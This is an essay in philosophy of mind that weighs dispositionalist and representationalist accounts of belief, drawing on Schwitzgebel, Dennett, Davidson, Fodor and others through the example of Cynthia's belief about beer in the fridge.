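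### Should we look beneath the surface?

In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel calls his approach superficialism because it defines belief without reference to how the mind works underneath. He imagines an alien, Alpha-1, whose inner workings we don't know. It goes to the fridge when it wants a beer, feels surprised if it finds none, and sometimes thinks, "There's beer in the fridge, yes!" Schwitzgebel thinks this is enough for Alpha-1 to believe that there is beer in the fridge, whatever we later find inside it. Someone who defines belief by its underlying workings could refuse to call this belief, but would then need another word for what Alpha-1 has in common with us.

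He also presents representationalists with a dilemma. If they say that anyone with the right dispositions thereby has a stored representation, their view is effectively dispositionalism. If they make specific claims about how minds store contents, they are more likely to be wrong, and their claims are less relevant to what we usually want to know when we ask what someone believes. The second option isn't obviously bad, though, because psychologists can test specific claims, as Potts did with his proposal that people remember rankings as a line.

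Schwitzgebel has changed his mind about how much such tests could matter. In a 2016 post, also called *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he wrote that if scientists ever found the exact structure a person has when she believes her daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day. By 2022, he thought the case for superficialism would be weaker but might survive if Mandelbaum were entirely right about the mind's architecture.

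### Dennett's patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends interpretationism by asking when a pattern is really present in some data. He prints several frames of 900 dots that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, with different amounts of random error added. He counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every dot.

A full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Suppose all but nine dots in a frame fit a rule. Ten bits are enough to pick out any dot, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, so listing the nine exceptions takes about 90 bits. Even if stating the rule takes another 100, the whole description takes only about 190.

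Dennett takes beliefs to be patterns in what people do, and attributing beliefs to people lets us describe their behavior much more briefly. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at her, but it would be hard to predict this by tracing the light to her eyes and the signals through her nerves.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he has to work harder but makes fewer mistakes. Both can get rich betting on the next dot, and Dennett doesn't think we have to say that only one has found the real pattern.

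Similarly, whether it is better to attribute a vague belief or a specific one depends on what we want to predict. Suppose Cynthia's roommate bets on what Cynthia will do when she wants a beer. If the roommate remembers only that Cynthia thinks there is beer in the fridge, she can predict where Cynthia will walk. If she remembers that Cynthia thinks there is Lucky Lager in the door, she can also predict where Cynthia will reach and whether she will frown at a Pabst, but she has more to keep up to date.

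Fodor thought we can see such clear patterns in what people do because they have sentences in their heads. Dennett, who called this view "industrial-strength Realism" in 1991, offers another explanation. He made a second set of frames in which black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program then repeatedly picked three neighboring dots at random and gave all three the color of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although the program contained no instruction to draw bars. Dennett thinks language similarly makes our states of mind look more definite than they are, because words are separate units. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* also suggests that we understand one another in a largely nonverbal way, and divide this understanding into separate beliefs only because we need to talk about it.

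If Dennett is right, Cynthia's remark that there's Lucky Lager in the door may be more definite than whatever made her get off the couch. But his frames show only that sharp edges can arise without a sharp rule producing them, and he doesn't claim to have refuted Fodor.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson used temperature to explain how beliefs can be real even if we can describe them in more than one way. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson points out that the air can be at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures, and Davidson thought we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts. More than one set of sentences may do this equally well.

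The comparison helps explain how a belief can have content without a matching sentence in the head. Air can be at 0 degrees without containing a zero. The numbers are useful because relations among them correspond to relations among temperatures, such as one being warmer than another. Likewise, we can use relations among contents to keep track of how Cynthia's states are related. For example, "there's Lucky Lager in the door" entails "there's beer in the fridge", so if she learns the fridge has no beer, we can expect her to stop looking for Lucky Lager there.

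The comparison doesn't fit differences in specificity, however. We can convert a temperature between the two scales with the formula

F = 1.8C + 32,

and no information is lost in either direction. We can get from "there's Lucky Lager in the door" to "there's beer in the fridge", but we can't get back. These contents are more like "15 degrees Celsius" and "between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius". Davidson was thinking of Quine's rival translations, which suit the comparison better.

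Revising the comparison in this way makes it easier to understand what Fodor and Schwitzgebel disagree about, but gives us no reason to side with either. When a forecaster says that it is between 10 and 20 degrees outside, we assume that a thermometer would give a more exact answer, which seems at first to favor Fodor. But some things have no exact temperature. The air near a kitchen's ceiling is usually warmer than the air near the floor, so the kitchen can be at about 20 degrees even though there is no fact about whether it is at 20.3 or 20.4. Each small pocket of air still has its own temperature. Schwitzgebel, who is a realist about neurons, can say that Cynthia's belief is like the temperature of the kitchen, while Fodor would say it is like the temperature of a well-stirred glass of water.

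Dennett has a different objection, which is that two good interpretations of a person, unlike two temperature scales, can lead us to expect different things. Suppose Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella believes and wants, but sometimes make different predictions about her behavior, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is right some of the time, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would improve his interpretation. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs, even if they disagree about something important.

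This is a stronger claim than we need for Cynthia. "She believes there's beer in the fridge" and "she believes there's Lucky Lager in the door" never lead to conflicting predictions, so we can accept both even if Dennett is wrong about Ella.

### Do dispositions need an inner cause?

A fragile glass won't break until something hits it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition to act likewise produces no action without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. They then ask what that is:

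- If it is a state of the brain, it differs from one believer to another. The belief that there is beer in the fridge would then be a huge collection of unrelated brain states, and they don't see how such a collection could affect behavior in predictable ways.
- If it is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a representation, and the view hardly differs from their own.

The dispositionalist could deny that beliefs cause anything. But Schwitzgebel accepts that people draw conclusions from their beliefs, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that drawing a conclusion is a causal process.

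The comparison with glass gives representationalists less support than they need. Cynthia's sudden desire for a beer is a mental event, and it could trigger her disposition to go to the fridge without first activating a representation with the content "there's beer in the fridge". It also doesn't matter much that different brain states underlie the same belief. Glass, ice and china are fragile for different reasons, but we can still predict that they will break if we drop them. Representationalists have to allow for such variety too, since nobody has found one type of brain state that all representations of beer share.

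In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel compares the demand for a matching representation to insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would cause her outgoing behavior. Something inside extraverts does explain why they like parties, but it needn't be a switch. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree about personality traits but not about beliefs. They say that Barack Obama's conscientiousness can help us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, but that it isn't a particular thing in his mind that interacts with his perceptions to move his hands, whereas they think a belief is such a thing.

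Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from experiments in which one belief seems to change another. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time and then asked them to tell others that this boring task was fun. Some were paid $20 for lying and others $1, and those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so the people who lied for it had evidence that they had behaved badly. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task really was fun.

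This explanation treats beliefs as causes, and a dispositionalist should be able to say how it could be true. But it doesn't require the belief to have one exact content. It works equally well if people were bothered by the belief "I lied for a dollar", "I misled a stranger for almost nothing" or "I did something shabby just now".

*The Non-Reificatory Approach to Belief* (2017) rejects the assumption that beliefs are inner things. A defender of this view still has to explain what we mean when we say that Cynthia went to the fridge *because* she believed there was beer in it. Jackson and Pettit's program explanations offer one way to do so, since they can cite a belief that isn't the inner state that moved her.

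If every human believer had a matching representation, the two sides would still disagree substantively about what some people believe. Schwitzgebel describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent, but is surprised when a woman says something clever. Even if this man has stored the representation "women and men are equally intelligent", Schwitzgebel would not say that he fully believes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that he does, and that he may also believe the opposite.

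### Hemlock, alarm clocks and Napoleon

Moore and Botterill argue that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype. Socrates believed that his cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Most people with that belief would put the cup down. This is the kind of objection that Chisholm and Geach made to behaviorism, and Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel has underestimated it. They divide beliefs into three groups:

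- Some usually lead to familiar behavior because people share customs and preferences, as when someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella.
- Some lead to very different behavior in different people. Someone who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train.
- Some have little connection with anything most people want, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena.

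Moore and Botterill complain that dispositionalists take their examples from the first group. They think that even in this group, we are noticing what people commonly want rather than something about the belief itself. If a person who objected to alcohol learned that there was beer in the fridge, she might throw it out. Beliefs can also move between groups. Someone may know for years that the rocks under her feet contain lithium and do nothing about it until manufacturers urgently need lithium for batteries.

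They conclude that beliefs are unlike personality traits. A greedy person tends to act greedily, but a belief by itself doesn't incline anyone to do anything in particular. It is information that a person can use in endless ways. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long various means of transport take to get from one to the other.

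Schwitzgebel partly answers this by including dispositions that depend on other mental states in his stereotypes, such as going to the fridge *if one wants a beer*. Behaviorists wanted to define beliefs without mentioning other mental states. He agrees that nobody could list every disposition in a stereotype. We can't list everything a smart person is disposed to do either, but we can still recognize smart people.

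Moore and Botterill also say little about feelings and inferences when they discuss beliefs such as the belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena. They consider only whether the believer would say so. She would also be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking a house as the place where he died, and if she knew that St. Helena was an island, she would conclude that he died on one. Neither the surprise nor the inference depends much on what she wants.

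But they are right that we usually work out what a believer will do from the content of her belief. Schwitzgebel's own example supports them. We have never met anyone who believes that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, so we can't have learned a stereotype for this belief by watching people who had it. Yet we know roughly how such a person would behave. We seem to start with what it would mean for the ball to be full of custard and work out what it would make sense for someone who thought so to do. A dispositionalist can accept this as an account of how *we* group dispositions together, without assuming that the believer has a representation with the same content.

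If beliefs are information, as Moore and Botterill think, we still don't know which information Cynthia used, because information that there is Lucky Lager in the door is also information that there is beer in the fridge. Moore and Botterill add that some beliefs are more like images than sentences. A description of a friend's face would fit many other people, but we recognize the friend at once. Cynthia may remember the fridge door in this way.

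### Which dispositions did she manifest?

A representationalist might suspect that dispositionalists have only renamed the problem. Cynthia has a vast number of dispositions, and we can still ask which of them she manifested when she stood up.

This question is usually easy for ordinary dispositions. When a glass falls off a table and breaks on the kitchen tiles, it manifests its dispositions to break when it falls, to break when it falls three feet, and to break when it falls onto tile. It can manifest all three at once because falling three feet onto tile is one way of falling. Likewise, when Cynthia wants a beer and walks to the fridge, she manifests a disposition that belongs to the stereotypes of many beliefs about the beer, and we don't have to assign it to just one of them.

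Alice is a harder case. She wanted to send e-mail and to see her assistant, and each desire disposed her to go to the office. If she went only to see her assistant, she manifested just the second disposition, but we could not learn this from a list of her dispositions. A doctor has a similar problem when a patient dies after swallowing two poisons, either of which could have killed him. To find out which one did, she has to learn what happened inside his body.

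Schwitzgebel accepts that something in Alice's head explains what she did, so he can allow us to look there for the explanation. But he also writes that once we have described someone's dispositions, "the case is closed." Describing Alice's dispositions may settle what she believes, but we would still need to explain why she went to the office.

A dispositionalist should say that the two versions of Cynthia who retrieve different contents on the couch each had both beliefs all along, and differed only in what happened in their minds before they stood up. Psychologists could still try to find out which of these events took place, if minds work that way, but a dispositionalist can say what Cynthia believed without answering that question.

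### Does conscious thought fix the content?

Some philosophers think conscious experience gives our thoughts a definite content. In reply to Quine, John Searle argued that he knows from his own case whether he means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", even if an observer couldn't tell from his behavior. Terence Horgan and George Graham similarly argue that consciously thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and that this difference determines which of the two a person is thinking about.

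Even if they are right, Cynthia may not have consciously thought about the brand. She may have pictured a cold bottle and stood up, or stood up while thinking about something else. Searle held that an unconscious belief is a state of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts, and that it gets its content from the thoughts it can cause. But Cynthia's state can cause more than one thought. She will think of beer if we ask whether there is any, and of Lucky Lager if we ask what kind. Like dispositionalism, Searle's account therefore allows her to have both beliefs and doesn't identify which one made her get up.

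Suppose instead that the words "there's beer in the fridge" did run through her mind. We would then know the content of one conscious thought, but not whether it caused her to stand up or merely accompanied whatever did. The thought also would not rule out a belief about Lucky Lager.

Schwitzgebel makes conscious experience an important part of his stereotypes but doesn't let any single experience determine what a person believes. He describes a mother, Geraldine, who sometimes sincerely denies, even to herself, that her teenage son smokes marijuana. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious and doesn't believe his denials. If we relied only on her conscious thoughts, her belief would seem to change from hour to hour, and we couldn't say what she believed while she was absorbed in her work.

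### Can a belief be real without one exact content?

Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is an abstract point, not a part we could find by cutting an object open, but physicists use it to describe real forces. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that could enclose every sock he has ever lost. We can define both points precisely, but only the center of gravity is useful to science. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, notes that Dennett once called his view of belief instrumentalism, later regretted the term, and came to call himself a sort of realist, though not of Fodor's kind.

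Some readers took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no effects. He replies that if we can reliably predict something by citing beliefs, we have found a causal power. An English "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will believe they can eat for nothing. Changing the color of the letters will make less difference. The example is good evidence that what people take the sign to mean affects what they do, but it doesn't require everyone in the crowd to have a belief with exactly the same content, since some may expect a sandwich and others just something to eat.

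Krzysztof Posłajko argues in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) that beliefs exist as social constructions but aren't real. He associates anti-realism with the claims that belief attributions don't track objective similarities between people, that beliefs don't cause anything, and that no scientific account of their content will succeed. Curry replies in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that the reasons for thinking socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons for thinking they are real, even by Posłajko's definition of "real". Amir Horowitz is more skeptical about content. He thinks that when we successfully predict people by attributing beliefs to them, we learn something about the logical structure of their minds, but not that they have inner states with content. On his view, Cynthia might have a definite inner structure that isn't about either beer in general or Lucky Lager.

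Adam Toon treats talk of beliefs as a useful fiction, in which we speak as if people had something like written sentences in their heads. We could then compare the question about Cynthia to asking for Sherlock Holmes's blood type. Conan Doyle didn't specify it in his stories, and there is nothing else to check.

We don't have to conclude that beliefs aren't real just because Cynthia's belief has no unique content. People who believe that there is beer in the fridge resemble one another in what they do, feel and infer, even if some of them also have a brand in mind. Similarly, a mountain can block the wind even though it has no exact edge. To conclude that beliefs aren't real, we would need some other reason, such as that they have no effects.

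Schwitzgebel has little interest in what belief *really* is. In 2000, he compared the question to asking whether the ace is really the highest card, regardless of which game people are playing. We can choose how to use the word "belief", and dispositionalism may be the more useful choice for most of what we want to know about one another, but that choice doesn't affect whether Cynthia's mind stores a separate representation of Lucky Lager.
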